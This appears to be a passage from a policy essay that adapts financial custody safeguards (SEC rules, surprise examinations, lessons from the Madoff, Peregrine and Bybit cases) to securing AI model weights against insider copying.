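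- The form goes promptly to an officer or director whom the board has chosen and who is not one of the people with access.
- An independent accountant inspects the securities at least three times a year, at least twice without warning, and sends the SEC a certificate each time.

The rule also lets the fund withdraw securities only to sell or exchange them, to back a loan, or for other transactions in the ordinary course of managing them. A withdrawal for any other reason breaks the rule, even if two officers open the vault together and sign every form.

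Rule 17f-2 fits the insider problem at a laboratory better than the custody rule for advisers does. The adviser rule protects clients' property from an outside firm and treats that firm as a single body. A fund owns its securities, as a laboratory owns its weights, so rule 17f-2 has to protect the assets from the people who run the fund. It therefore restricts access by named individuals, and even the fund's president cannot go to the vault alone.

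But the president can go to the vault with a subordinate. The board chooses everyone on the list, and the person who receives the forms is another insider, so a president who dominates the board could fill every position with allies. This may be acceptable for funds because the accountant will eventually notice a missing certificate, but an accountant would not notice that a model had been copied. A rule for weights could keep the named individuals, joint access, stated purpose and outside record, but at least one of the people at the vault would have to come from outside the company.

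The vault requirement is outdated. In January 2021, SEC staff let a fund hold its own interests in loans without strictly complying with the rule, on certain conditions, according to Vedder Price's *SEC Staff No-Action Letter Permits Funds to Self-Custody Certain Loan Interests*. A law on model weights would do better to specify who must act together and leave the technology to regulations, which are easier to update.

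### The SEC's 2026 proposal for crypto keys

The SEC returned to joint approval on October 1, 2026, when it proposed new crypto custody rules (IA-7023). Part of the proposal would allow self-custody, with the adviser holding the private keys. *SEC Proposed a Crypto Custody Framework for Investment Advisers and Regulated Funds* reports that Peirce had to explain that investors would not hold their own keys.

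The adviser could use self-custody only after finding that no permitted custodian was available for the asset, and would have to repeat that finding every quarter. CryptoDesk's *The SEC Just Proposed a New Crypto Custody Rule* (2026) adds that the adviser rule would cover only crypto assets that count as funds or securities, which would leave out many tokens.

The most detailed public account is Bureaucracy Times' *Self-Custody, Provided It Isn't Yours* (2026), a blog post by an author who owns bitcoin and wants investors to hold their own keys. By that account, an adviser holding even part of a client's keys would have to:

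- put each finding that no custodian is available in writing;
- document its own expertise in holding crypto;
- have two people authorise every transaction;
- keep each client's crypto at addresses it uses for nobody else;
- obtain an internal control report;
- send clients a quarterly statement that gives their address on the blockchain (the public ledger of transactions) and urges them to check the balance there.

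Each client would also sign an agreement under which the crypto generally stays out of reach of the adviser's creditors.

According to Bureaucracy Times, the SEC estimated that the whole proposal would cost about $4.06 billion over ten years with future costs discounted at 3 percent a year, or $3.45 billion at 7 percent. It could put a dollar value on only about $1.5 million or $1.3 million of benefits, depending on the discount rate, because it had no way to price the main benefit, that more investors could hold crypto through advisers and funds. Self-custody was the largest cost, at about $434,000 a year for each adviser. Five laboratories paying that much would spend about $2.2 million a year in total. A weights custodian would need more expensive staff than an adviser does, but even ten times that sum would be small compared with the cost of training one frontier model.

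The weak point is that the adviser decides whether a qualified custodian is available. The SEC accepts that such a custodian lowers the risk of theft compared with self-custody, but an adviser that would rather hold the keys has a reason not to search thoroughly for one. According to CryptoDesk, the SEC has yet to settle how to test availability and what evidence advisers should keep.

A laboratory would have the same reason, and at first it would be correct to say that no custodian existed. A weights law could borrow the fallback for those early years if a regulator made the quarterly finding. Until a custodian opened, the laboratory would keep its weights under a two-person rule, and one of the two people would be an outsider. The laboratory's permission to keep the weights would lapse as soon as the regulator found that a licensed custodian could take over.

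### A share of the key for the client

The SEC also considered splitting the key between the adviser and each client, so that neither could move the crypto alone and every transfer would need the client's explicit approval. The SEC acknowledged that this would reduce the risk of an adviser making unauthorised transfers, but instead proposed forbidding advisers to share key material with anyone outside the firm, including clients.

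Bureaucracy Times reports three objections in the SEC's economic analysis. A client who lost a key share could lose the crypto for good. Clients might guard their shares less carefully than the SEC can require an adviser to guard them. An adviser who trades frequently could miss opportunities while waiting for the client's approval. The blog accepts that the first two objections concern safety, but argues that the third puts the adviser's strategy ahead of the client's control.

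That is a little unfair to the SEC, since clients pay for the strategy and lose money when a trade comes too late. Still, the objections are much weaker for model weights. Ordinary investors do lose keys, but a professional institution that a regulator could inspect would hold the outside share of a model's key, and spare shares could replace a lost one. Delay remains a real problem, though a laboratory's routine requests need no human approval if the software meets fixed conditions.

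The "possession or control" test in the abandoned 2023 proposal was closer to what custody of model weights requires. The 2026 self-custody option removes the custodian's veto to allow wider access to crypto. An adviser's two approvers could both work for the same owner, like the two officers at a fund's vault.

### How many approvers

Dividing a key does not have to mean that every holder must be present. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to make any three of five shares sufficient. Picture the key as the height at which a curve crosses the vertical axis of a graph. The curve is a parabola, otherwise chosen at random, and each holder receives one point on it. Three points determine a parabola, so any three holders can work out the key. Two points fit a parabola through every possible key, so two holders learn nothing. (The real method uses whole numbers that wrap around,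 like hours on a clock.)

Combining the shares recreates the key, so this must happen inside the custodian's sealed device. Alternatively, the device could hold the whole key and use it only after receiving three signed approvals. This is quicker and records who agreed, but anyone who could reprogram the device could reduce the number required from three to one.

A quorum is the number of approvers, out of a fixed group, who must agree to a release. Raising it makes theft harder but delay more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each approver is available 95 percent of the time and that an attacker has a 10 percent chance of corrupting any one of them through bribery or threats. Suppose also that the approvers are independent, so corrupting one makes it no easier to corrupt another.

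When three of five approvers must agree, there are ten ways for exactly three to be corrupt, each with a probability of 0.1³ × 0.9², for a total of 0.81 percent. Adding the cases with four or five corrupt approvers brings the total to about 0.86 percent. The same method gives the other figures below.

| Quorum | Enough approvers available | Enough corrupt to release | Enough corrupt to block |
|---|---|---|---|
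| 1 of 1 | 95% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 of 2 | 90.3% | 1% | 19% |
| 2 of 3 | 99.3% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 97.7% | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 7 | 99.6% | 0.02% | 2.6% |

Requiring three of five approvers is better than requiring two of three on every measure. About one request in a thousand would stall for lack of approvers, compared with seven under two of three. Requiring four of five is much safer against theft, but two corrupt approvers could then block every release, perhaps to extract money or help a competitor. Larger groups do even better in theory, but they cost more, and their members are more likely to assume that somebody else has read the request.

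Nobody has measured how corruptible the approvers of a model release would be, so the percentages are useful only for comparing quorums. They also depend on the approvers being independent, which a chief executive can easily undermine.

### When the approvers work for the same person

Suppose that a chief executive can dismiss one of the five approvers, who will therefore sign anything. The chief executive then needs only two of the other four to be corrupt, which raises the chance of a corrupt quorum from 0.9 percent to 5.2 percent. With two such approvers the chance is 27 percent, and with three the quorum offers no protection.

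A laboratory can influence approvers even if it cannot dismiss them. An approver may own shares in the laboratory, hope for a job there, or rely on its engineers to explain what a request means. A retired director who is friends with the chief executive could pass a formal test of independence and still find it awkward to refuse. The quorum would still appear to work to an inspector, who would see five names and five signatures.

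Counting the laboratory's approvers separately makes the arrangement much safer. Suppose two of the five approvers come from the laboratory and three from unrelated outside institutions. Under a three-of-five rule, a chief executive who controls both laboratory approvers needs only one corrupt outsider, and the chance of having one is 27 percent. If the rule instead requires one laboratory approver and two of the three outsiders, the chief executive needs two corrupt outsiders, and the chance falls to 2.8 percent. Each release still takes three signatures, and enough approvers are available about 99 percent of the time.

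The laboratory's signature then confirms that the company made the request, but it does not constrain the chief executive. It prevents the outsiders from releasing the model without the company's consent, much as a client's share of a crypto key would restrain an adviser.

The outside approvers also need protection. A regulator could appoint them for fixed terms, pay them from a levy on all laboratories, and dismiss them only for stated misconduct. The law could also bar them from owning shares in a laboratory, or working for one, for some years after their terms end. An approver might still give in to pressure, but would have less to lose by refusing.

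### What the approvers at Bybit could not see

In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in ether from Bybit, a crypto exchange based in Dubai. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit kept the ether in a cold wallet that required several people to sign each transfer, so a single dishonest employee could not have emptied it.

The thieves needed no dishonest employee because they tampered with the outside web software that Bybit's staff used to view and sign transactions. The screens showed a routine transfer to another Bybit wallet, but the message the staff signed replaced the code controlling the cold wallet. The thieves could then empty it without further approval. The signers had separate hardware devices for approving transactions, but these did not display the message in a form people could easily check.

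Every signer relied on the same false information, so more signers would have added little protection. In the example above, suppose there is also a 5 percent chance that one attack deceives everyone. The risk when three of five must approve then rises from 0.9 percent to 5.8 percent. Requiring five of seven lowers it only to 5.0 percent, because the extra approvers look at the same screen.

Approvers of a model release would be at least as easy to deceive. A request would identify a program by its measurement, a string of letters and digits that people can't interpret. If the laboratory's software displayed it as "routine evaluation, no export", all five approvers could in good faith approve a program that copied the weights to a disk.

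Each outside institution should check requests on its own equipment, using software from a different supplier, and work out the program's measurement for itself. The request should state, in fixed fields, which model it concerns, which machines will run it, what may leave those machines and when permission ends. Rule 17f-2 requires similar details on paper. The approver's signature must cover the exact fields in the request, so that nobody can change them afterwards.

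Bybit's signers had also unknowingly approved a change to the rules instead of a single payment. A separate process for rule changes, with a mandatory delay, might have given someone time to notice.

### A procedure for model weights

Not every request needs three signatures. If a laboratory made 40 requests a week and three people spent half an hour on each, the reviews would take 60 hours of working time a week, and the approvers would probably soon start approving requests without reading them. The table shows one way to divide the requests, using the group of two laboratory approvers and three outsiders. It applies the financial rules above, and its time limits are starting points for a regulator to adjust.

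| Request | Who must agree | When it takes effect | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine serving | Nobody, if the program and hardware are already approved | At once | No readable copy leaves the machines |
| New research access | One laboratory approver and one outsider | Within two working days | Named team, model version and output cap; ends after 90 days |
| Export of a copy | One laboratory approver and two outsiders | After seven days | Named recipient, under the same custody duty |
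| Change to the policy | One laboratory approver and all three outsiders | After 14 days, with notice to the regulator | The old policy applies until then |
| Emergency | One laboratory approver and one outsider | At once | Ends after 24 hours; no export and no policy change |

Routine serving covers nearly all key releases, and people become involved only if an automatic check fails.

Approving new research access takes judgement, but the outsider only has to decide whether the named team needs this version of the model and whether the program limits what leaves the enclave, not whether the research is worthwhile. Requests for a guardrail-free model should go through the stricter procedure for exports, even if the files never leave the building. The same applies if the chief executive asks. Listing "productivity" as the purpose on the form would not be sufficient.

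Exports should be rare. A laboratory that moves to a new data centre can send encrypted files there and ask the custodian to approve the new machines, without anyone making a readable copy. An outside body that wants to test the model can use the same method. A readable copy might still be necessary if the recipient's hardware cannot run an enclave. The seven-day wait gives the third outsider and the regulator enough time to object, but only if they receive the request on the first day.

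All three outsiders must agree to a policy change, because whoever lowers the quorum or raises the output cap can take many copies later. But this lets any one of them block a change, and if each has a 10 percent chance of being corrupt, there is a 27 percent chance that at least one is. A blocked change leaves the old policy in force, which is usually tolerable, and the laboratory could appeal to the regulator. Replacing an approver should also count as a policy change, because otherwise the chief executive could wait for a friendlier group.

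The regulator would receive a numbered record of each decision, including refusals, but would take no part in approving releases. Rule 17f-2 requires a fund to keep its forms for at least a year. Records for weights should be kept longer, since someone might first use a stolen copy years after taking it.

### Emergencies

An emergency procedure is the obvious choice for a dishonest executive because it needs fewer approvers, they are in a hurry, and refusing may look irresponsible. If the chief executive controls the laboratory's approver, only one of the three outsiders needs to be corrupt, and the risk returns to 27 percent. An emergency release should therefore be faster than an ordinary one without allowing anything more dangerous.

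Some emergencies require access to the weights. A fire might destroy a data centre, and the laboratory might have to run the model on machines the custodian has not yet listed. Or attackers might exploit a flaw in widely used software, and the laboratory's security team might need a model that normally only another team can use. In both cases an approved program in an enclave is enough, so nobody needs a readable copy. If the flaw is in the approved program itself, the laboratory could switch to an older version that the custodian had approved and kept in reserve.

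Other emergencies call for stopping the model, such as when large amounts of data start leaving the enclave. Any one approver should be able to stop it alone, because a mistaken pause does less damage than a completed theft. To keep one approver from using a pause as leverage over the company, the pause could end after 24 hours unless a second approver from a different institution confirmed it. Because hospitals or power companies may rely on the model, the approver might also need a way to pause research and internal use while leaving the public service running.

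The 95 percent availability figure does not apply at three in the morning. If each outside institution relies on one person who answers the phone half the time at that hour, at least two of the three will answer on only half of all nights, and at least one on 87.5 percent. Each institution should therefore provide a staffed duty desk instead of a single named person. If each desk answers 95 percent of the time, at least one of the three will answer on all but about one night in 8,000.

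The regulator should review every emergency release within a week, and a second release for the same reason should need ordinary approval. A laboratory that regularly declares emergencies probably has a staffing problem or is testing how closely the approvers read its requests.

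## Checking without warning: surprise examinations and the Madoff fraud

An approval procedure covers only the requests that people submit. To find out whether anyone has released a model without asking, an outsider has to compare the records with the machines without warning the laboratory. In finance, an accountant makes the equivalent check in a surprise examination, which took its present form after Bernard Madoff's fraud. SEC staff looked into Madoff's business five times between 1992 and 2008, but never asked the one outside body that could have told them his customers' investments did not exist.

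### A firm that kept its customers' securities itself

Madoff founded his firm in 1960 as a broker-dealer. Two of its three divisions did real trading. The third, on a separate floor that few employees could enter, managed money for thousands of customers and made up the results. According to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York in *Securities Investor Protection Corporation v. Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities LLC*, the firm presented itself as both the customers' adviser and the custodian of their securities. Customers kept only the right to deposit money and request withdrawals.

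Customers' money went into an account at JPMorgan Chase, and Madoff used it to pay other customers' withdrawals, which made the business a Ponzi scheme. The firm invented trades, backdated them to get suitable prices, and printed them on customers' statements. The last statements, for November 30, 2008, showed that the firm owed customers a net $64.8 billion.

Those statements could have been contradicted by an outside record at the Depository Trust Company, the central depository that holds most American shares and records how many belong to each bank or broker's account. Customers believed that Madoff's firm held their shares there in its own name. The trustee who later wound up the firm found that it had settled only a few isolated trades for customers at the depository.

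The firm's auditor should have noticed. Friehling & Horowitz had three employees, one of them semi-retired, and an office in a strip mall outside New York. David Friehling, its only certified accountant, signed reports from 1991 to 2008 stating that he had reviewed the controls over customers' securities. According to the SEC's *Complaint* against him, he did only three things that even resembled audit tests:

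- He let Madoff's firm choose which customers would receive forms asking them to confirm their balances, and never compared the replies with the firm's records. The customers could check the forms only against statements that the firm had written.
- He counted the paper certificates on the firm's premises and ignored the much larger holdings that were supposedly at the depository.
- He occasionally asked banks to confirm cash balances but left out the account that received billions of dollars from customers, although it appeared in the firm's ledger for at least eight of the years he audited.

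Friehling and his family also had accounts at the firm and had withdrawn more than $5.5 million from them since 2000. He told the accountants' professional body that he did no audit work, so other accountants did not review his audits. He later pleaded guilty.

### Five inquiries and no outside confirmation

H. David Kotz, the SEC's inspector general, investigated how the agency had missed the fraud and summarised his findings for senators in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009). Between June 1992 and December 2008 the SEC received six substantive complaints about Madoff. One arrived in several versions between 2000 and 2005. The last version, titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs, including returns that were too steady to be real and options trades too large for the market.

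In 1992 SEC examiners asked for the depository's records, but they got them from Madoff. Kotz thought there was an excellent chance the SEC would have uncovered the fraud then if it had gone to the depository itself.

In 2004 and 2005, two SEC offices examined Madoff's firm at the same time without knowing about each other, until Madoff told one team that the other already had the information it wanted. One team drafted a letter asking the brokers' self-regulatory body for trading data, but never sent it because the data would take too long to review. For the other team, an assistant director contacted the institution through which Madoff said he settled his trades and asked about a particular period. The institution replied that his account had shown no activity in that period. The assistant director did not follow up, and the examiners testified that they never saw the reply.

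Enforcement staff came closest to catching Madoff, in an investigation that opened in 2006. They asked the self-regulatory body whether he had held options on a certain date, learned that he had held none, and did not follow up. Madoff also gave them his account number at the depository, DTC, and thought he was finished. He expected that on Monday "they'll call DTC and this will be over", the ABA Journal reported, but nobody called. He confessed in December 2008, when customers were asking for billions of dollars that he did not have.

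Kotz found no evidence that anyone had bribed or pressured the SEC staff. Many of them were inexperienced, they were looking for a different offence, trading ahead of customers, and they accepted Madoff's explanations even when these were implausible. The inquiries also did some harm, because Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him, and some of them invested as a result. A weak examination of model weights could have a similar effect, because a laboratory could show the certificate to anyone who raised doubts.

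### What customers lost and recovered

Much of the $64.8 billion had never existed, so the customers' actual loss was smaller. The bankruptcy court accepted the trustee's method, which calculated each customer's loss as the cash they paid in minus what they took out. The trustee's second payment to customers totaled $6.733 billion, or 33.556 percent of each allowed claim, which implies allowed claims of about $20 billion.

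By August 2026 the trustee had recovered, or reached agreements to recover, $15.485 billion, according to his public account of the case (Madoff Recovery Initiative, 2026). In February 2026 SIPC, the body that compensates customers of failed US brokers, announced a seventeenth payment, bringing the total to about 72.8 percent of each claim still open (SIPC, 2026). By then, 1,547 of the 2,291 accounts with allowed claims had received everything due to them. A separate Justice Department fund of forfeited assets has paid more than $4.3 billion to 40,930 victims, or 93.71 percent of their losses.

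This is a remarkable recovery, though it has taken over 17 years. It was possible because banks, investment funds and customers who had withdrawn more than they paid in had money they could give back. Returning a copied model may not undo the loss, because the person who returns it may have kept another copy.

### What the SEC changed

This table's pairing of failures at Madoff's firm with the SEC's 2009 amendments is an interpretation, because the amendments responded to several frauds. Still, each failure has a fairly clear counterpart.

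| Failure at Madoff's firm | Requirement after the amendments | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The firm wrote the customers' statements | The custodian sends statements straight to clients | Little help if the adviser is the custodian |
| Nobody compared the holdings with the depository's records | For in-house custody, an accountant verifies that holdings match an outside custodian's records | Works only if an outside record exists |
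| The auditor had one certified accountant and avoided review | For in-house custody, the accountant must belong to a firm that the national audit supervisor inspects | Inspectors see only some of the firm's work |
| The firm chose which customers to ask | The accountant chooses the date and seeks confirmation from custodian and clients | The adviser supplies the list of accounts |
| Contradictory replies led nowhere | The accountant reports a material discrepancy to the SEC within one business day | Someone at the SEC has to act on the report |

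The 2003 version of the rule excused an adviser from the surprise examination if the custodian sent the statements. This would have done little to stop Madoff, because his firm was the custodian. The firm registered as an adviser only in 2006, when it reported 23 of its thousands of customers, and the SEC's adviser examiners did not visit before he confessed.

The SEC considered banning in-house custody but decided against it. Many small investors have accounts that combine advice and brokerage at a single firm, and a ban might have made those accounts unavailable. This concern would not apply to a law on model weights, which would affect no such customers.

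### A surprise examination, step by step

The procedure appears in the SEC's *Commission Guidance Regarding Independent Public Accountant Engagements Performed Pursuant to Rule 206(4)-2* (2010), which replaced instructions from 1966. Accountants may now test a sample instead of verifying every client's assets, as the old instructions required.

1. The adviser signs a written agreement with an independent accountant.
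2. The accountant chooses a date, gives the adviser no notice, and varies the date from year to year.
3. The adviser hands over its records of client assets and the names of the custodians. The records must include accounts that have closed or have a zero balance, since an adviser might empty an account and then close it.
4. The accountant picks a sample of accounts and obtains every purchase, sale, deposit and withdrawal in them since the last examination.
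5. The accountant asks the custodian to confirm what each account held on the chosen date and in whose name.
6. The accountant asks the client to confirm the same holdings, and also the deposits and withdrawals. If a client does not reply, the accountant has to find other evidence.
7. The accountant compares all the replies with the adviser's records.
8. Within 120 days of the chosen date, the accountant files a certificate with the SEC, with an opinion on whether the adviser kept the assets and records as the rule requires.

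The accountant must report any "material discrepancy" within one business day. The term means any serious breach of the custody or record-keeping rules, such as missing money, and could include an account in the wrong name. The short deadline prevents an adviser from persuading the accountant to wait for an explanation.

The client's reply in step 6 can reveal a forged withdrawal request that the custodian's reply would miss. If an adviser forges a client's signature, the custodian will confirm that the withdrawal took place and that the paperwork was in order, because it doesn't know, as the client does, that the request was false.

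### Statements from the custodian, and audited funds

Until 2009, an adviser could send clients their quarterly statements itself if it underwent the surprise examination, an option some clients liked for privacy. The SEC ended this option, reasoning that recent frauds had made direct delivery by the custodian more valuable than confidentiality. An adviser can check that the custodian sends the statements by receiving a copy of what was sent. Checking that they are available on the custodian's website is not enough, because it does not show that any client received one.

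An investment fund that has an annual audit instead of a surprise examination does not need the custodian's statements either. Like the examiner, the auditor verifies that the fund's assets exist and asks investors to confirm their holdings, but the auditor also tests valuations and fees. The adviser knows roughly when the audit will happen but not which transactions the auditor will test, and the SEC thought this created enough of the uncertainty that a surprise examination does. It was more concerned that investors get no regular report from the custodian, and asked its staff to look for a remedy that would keep the fund's positions confidential.

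A law on weights would face the same problem, because the public cannot receive a list of every model and machine at a laboratory. The custodian could send the full statement to the regulator and publish a short version giving the numbers of models held, exports and refusals. It could also send each person who approves releases a monthly list of the releases made in their name. An approver could then spot an unfamiliar release, as a client can spot a withdrawal they never requested.

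### What examinations cost and whether they work

The SEC estimates that 1,491 small firms, most of the advisers that undergo surprise examinations, pay about $15,000 a year each. An adviser that keeps assets in-house pays about $183,000 for the examination, because it covers every client, and $366,000 for the internal control report. Accountants' fees under the rule total roughly $177 million a year.

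Compliance has been patchy. In March 2013 the SEC's examination staff published a risk alert reporting custody problems at more than 140 advisers, about a third of those whose recent examinations had turned up significant deficiencies. Some advisers did not realise that, for instance, serving as a client's trustee or knowing a client's password gave them custody. Some accountants filed their certificates late. Some surprise examinations seemed predictable because they took place at the same time every year.

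The effect on fraud is harder to judge. In four of the six cases the SEC listed in 2009, an independent custodian held the assets, so outside custody alone had not prevented theft. Comparing advisers who undergo the examination with those who do not would be misleading, because the rule exempts many of those with the least access to client money. A fall in discovered frauds could mean that there was less fraud or that examiners were missing more of it. There is much better evidence for the narrower claim that confirming holdings with an outsider exposes assets that do not exist. Kotz's experts concluded that the data requested in the unsent 2004 letter would have revealed Madoff's fraud.

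### Peregrine and the post office box

Confirming records with an outside party helps only if the request reaches that party. Peregrine Financial Group was a futures broker in Iowa, a type of firm that can serve as a qualified custodian for some assets. For nearly 20 years its founder, Russell Wasendorf, took customers' money and forged bank statements to hide the shortfall, which had grown to more than $200 million by the time he confessed in July 2012.

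Auditors had tried to check with the bank by posting confirmation forms to the address on its statements, but Wasendorf had forged the statements and put his own post office box on them. He collected the forms, filled in false balances and posted them back. The fraud collapsed when the industry's self-regulatory body began sending confirmation requests electronically, directly to the banks. A court sentenced Wasendorf to 50 years in prison.

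Both the confirmation request and the reply must therefore bypass the person under examination, and the examiner must get the contact details from another source. At a laboratory, a web page built by its own engineers could serve the same purpose as the post office box by showing a reassuring list of machines and key releases. An examiner should ask the custodian for the release log, the cloud company for the list of rented machines, and the chip maker for the keys used to check attestation reports.

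### Examining model weights

The accountant's steps can be adapted for a laboratory whose custodian holds the keys. They might be carried out during the audits that some state AI laws require, which a later section covers, but an audit that the laboratory schedules would not be a surprise.

The order in which an examiner collects evidence matters more for model weights than for financial assets, because a laboratory employee can delete an illicit copy in seconds, whereas an adviser cannot replace $6 million in missing shares in an afternoon. The examiner should therefore start outside the laboratory and collect the records of the custodian, the cloud company and the approvers before anyone at the laboratory knows that an examination has begun.

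The examiner next checks the fingerprints, which programmers call hashes. Calculating the fingerprint of a two-terabyte model takes under seven minutes if the file is read at 5 gigabytes a second. The examiner can fingerprint the encrypted file without a key, but this does not show what is inside it. Checking the weights themselves would require a program approved by the custodian to calculate the fingerprint inside an enclave and send out only the result.

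A matching fingerprint shows only that the file is the one the laboratory registered, and the laboratory could have registered a file full of zeros instead of the real model. The same approved program should therefore put a set of questions to both the registered model and the one that the laboratory's staff use. The examiner would then compare the probabilities that the two models assign to possible answers, and would expect them to be very close but not identical, because different chips round numbers slightly differently.

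The examiner then checks that each key release in the custodian's log matches either a standing approval for routine serving or a signed request, and that it also matches the record of a machine starting up. If a laboratory's machines collect keys 2,000 times a day, the log will have 730,000 entries a year. Software can check all of them, so the examiner does not need to take a sample and can spend the time on entries that do not match.

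This comparison is worthless if somebody can edit the log. A common protection is to include the previous entry's fingerprint in each new entry, so that altering an old entry changes every later fingerprint. The custodian could send the regulator the last fingerprint of each day. If somebody later removed a release from March, the log's fingerprints would no longer match those the regulator had received since then. This method does not detect a release that the custodian never recorded, so the examiner also needs the machines' own records.

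Administrators may know about things that aren't in any log. The examiner should interview them one at a time, without a manager present, and include some who have recently left. The questions should be concrete, such as who last asked for an exception to the access policy, what happened to the disks from the last data centre move, and what the administrator would do if the chief executive asked for a copy. The Madoff examiners asked Madoff many questions but believed his answers. The examiner needs to check whatever an administrator says about a disk or a request against a record that somebody else keeps.

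Finally, the examiner inspects the machines by matching serial numbers with the manufacturer's delivery records, looking for storage and network cables that are not on the plan, and checking the seals on equipment that contains enclaves.

### How much a sample can find

Sampling works well against a fraud like Madoff's, in which all the reported holdings were false. An accountant who picked one customer at random and asked the depository about that customer's shares would have found none, on any date during the decades the fraud lasted.

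An illicit copy of a model is much harder to find, because a thief needs only one. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 storage machines and one of them contains an unregistered copy. An examiner who inspects 50 machines at random has a 5 percent chance of picking that one. If ten machines contained copies, the chance of picking at least one of them would be about 40 percent.

Surprise examinations can also miss brief violations. If somebody switches off the limit on outgoing data for a week and then restores it, one examination on a random day of the year has about a 2 percent chance of falling in that week. Twelve a year would raise the chance to about 21 percent, at twelve times the cost and disruption. Continuous records that the laboratory cannot alter would cover the whole year, so a surprise visit is most useful for testing whether those records are complete. The examiner could, for example,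 start an unapproved program on a machine and check whether the custodian's service withholds the key and logs the attempt.

### Proof of retention

A 2026 proposal for preserving retired models suggested a cheaper check, called proof of retention. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its released models for at least as long as the company exists, but outsiders have no way to tell whether a laboratory keeps such a promise. Under the proposal, the laboratory would register a fingerprint when it archives a model, then regularly publish a short mathematical proof that it still has the file. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights.

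The underlying technique, proof of retrievability, has existed for years. In a simple version, the holder divides the file into blocks and registers a fingerprint that lets a checker verify any single block. The checker then requests random blocks, and the holder has to produce them. A two-terabyte file has about 500 million blocks of four kilobytes. If 1 percent of them are missing, a request for 460 random blocks has a 99 percent chance of including at least one missing block. To guard against smaller losses, the holder first adds redundant data, so that a few missing blocks can be rebuilt from the rest. In more elaborate versions, the holder sends a short result calculated from the blocks instead of the blocks themselves, which keeps their contents secret.

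Storing a multi-terabyte model would cost only a few hundred dollars a year, or about $10,000 over 30 years with spare copies, according to the proposal.

A weights custodian could use such proofs to check its backups between visits. They would not replace the key tests discussed earlier, because a laboratory can keep an encrypted file in perfect condition after everyone has lost the key. They also do not show where the file is, since a holder who had deleted its copy could fetch the requested blocks from someone else's. The proposal is designed to ensure that at least one copy survives, but custody also has to ensure that nobody has an extra one, and a proof of retention does not show how many copies exist.

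### Why copying leaves no shortfall

All the financial checks depend on the fact that an account's balance last year, plus deposits and gains, minus withdrawals and losses, must equal its balance now. A theft breaks this equality unless someone falsifies a record, and confirming the balance with an outsider makes that difficult.

No such equation applies to files. A thief can copy a model just by reading it, and the machines that serve the model also read it many times a day, so no examination of the registered copy can reveal the theft.

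An examiner can prove that a particular device is empty by supplying enough random data to fill its entire storage and then asking for all of it back. If the device returns every byte, it had no room for anything else. Writing and reading back 30 terabytes at 5 gigabytes a second would take a little over three hours. This is a good way to check disks before they leave the building, but the examiner has to know about the device and its true capacity, so it doesn't help with a drive that somebody keeps at home.

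### Indirect evidence of a copy

The examiner has to rely on traces that copying, moving or using a model might leave. None is conclusive, and some can reveal much more than others.

| Evidence | What it could reveal | How a careful thief avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing data, measured by an outside network company | A bulk transfer | Sends a little each day, or carries out a drive |
| Storage logs | A complete read of the model with no matching server start | Copies during a genuine start |
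| Small differences planted in each copy | Which copy a leaked file came from | Keeps the file private, or alters it enough to erase the marks |
| Decoy files labelled as a guardrail-free model | Someone looking for one | Knows which files are decoys |
| Electricity use and chip deliveries | Large-scale use of an unregistered copy | Uses a few chips, or rents them elsewhere |
| Reports from staff | Almost anything | Acts alone |

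Traffic measurements are the most useful of the automatic checks because a terabyte is hard to send out quickly without being noticed. They are less effective against slow theft, but a daily cap limits what a slow thief can take. With a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, a thief who used a tenth of the allowance would need 1,000 days to send out a one-terabyte model. By then the model would probably be out of date, so the cap and the measurements together give reasonable protection against theft over the network. They don't prevent someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, which only locked rooms and searches at the door can address.

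Measuring electricity use is nearly useless for finding a single copy of a model. The 13 H100 chips needed to hold a trillion-weight model might draw 20 kilowatts, including cooling. In a data centre that uses 100 megawatts, that is one part in 5,000, far less than the ordinary variation from hour to hour.

The custodian could easily plant differences between copies by altering a few thousand weights very slightly in each one, in a pattern only it knew. If a copy appeared on the internet, the pattern would show which machine or team it came from. But an executive who wanted a private model for a political purpose would not publish it, so this evidence is most useful against thieves who leak the weights, and they are the least important threat here.

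People are probably the best source of evidence that a secret copy exists. The complaints about Madoff came largely from outsiders who had done their own calculations, and some private firms declined to invest because they could find nobody on the other side of his supposed trades. Copying a model and running it in secret usually takes help with storage, chips and software, and each helper is a possible witness. A regulator would have to handle their reports better than the SEC handled the six complaints it received about Madoff. Kotz was considering recommending that examiners check trading data with an outside party whenever they receive a specific allegation of fraud. Similarly, a specific report of copied weights could automatically trigger an unannounced inspection.

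How much reassurance a clean examination should give depends on how likely the examination was to find a problem. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that somebody has an illicit copy of the weights, and an examination would find half of such copies. If it finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2.6 percent. If it would find only one in ten, the chance falls only to 4.5 percent, which is too small a drop to justify issuing a certificate. In Madoff's case, an honest check with the depository would almost certainly have exposed the fraud.

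The examiner can conclude more by checking how the weights have been encrypted and who has had access to the keys. If the program that produced the weights encrypted them inside an enclave, if the custodian released keys only to approved programs, and if those programs could not export the files, then nobody had an opportunity to make a readable copy. Each of those conditions leaves records that an examiner can test. The report on the custodian's controls would have to be the main check for weights, whereas in finance the main check is the surprise count of assets, and the report supports it when custody is in-house.

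The certificate could state that the registered copy is intact, that every recorded key release matches an approval, and that the examiner found no failure of the lock since a given date. It should not state that no other copies exist. If the laboratory trained the model before the custodian arrived, the certificate should also give the number of people who could have copied the files before the custodian's arrival.

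## What a custodian could not prevent, and what it would cost

An adviser can lose a client a lot of money through excessive trading even when a custodian holds all the assets. Suppose an adviser replaces a client's whole $500,000 portfolio once a month, and each replacement costs 1 percent of the portfolio's value in commissions and differences between buying and selling prices. After a year, the client has lost about 11 percent, or $57,000, to these costs alone. The custodian settles each trade correctly and lists it on the statement, and an accountant who makes a surprise examination finds all the remaining assets in place.

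Some advisers cheat more subtly, by cherry-picking. They buy shares in one batch, wait to see how the price moves, and then assign the winning trades to themselves and the losing ones to clients. Regulators catch them by comparing the first-day profits on the two sets of trades. The custodian can supply some of the records, but nobody expects it to investigate why one account outperforms another. The SEC's abandoned 2023 proposal would have counted an adviser's discretionary trading authority as custody, but its examinations would still have checked for missing assets rather than improper trades.

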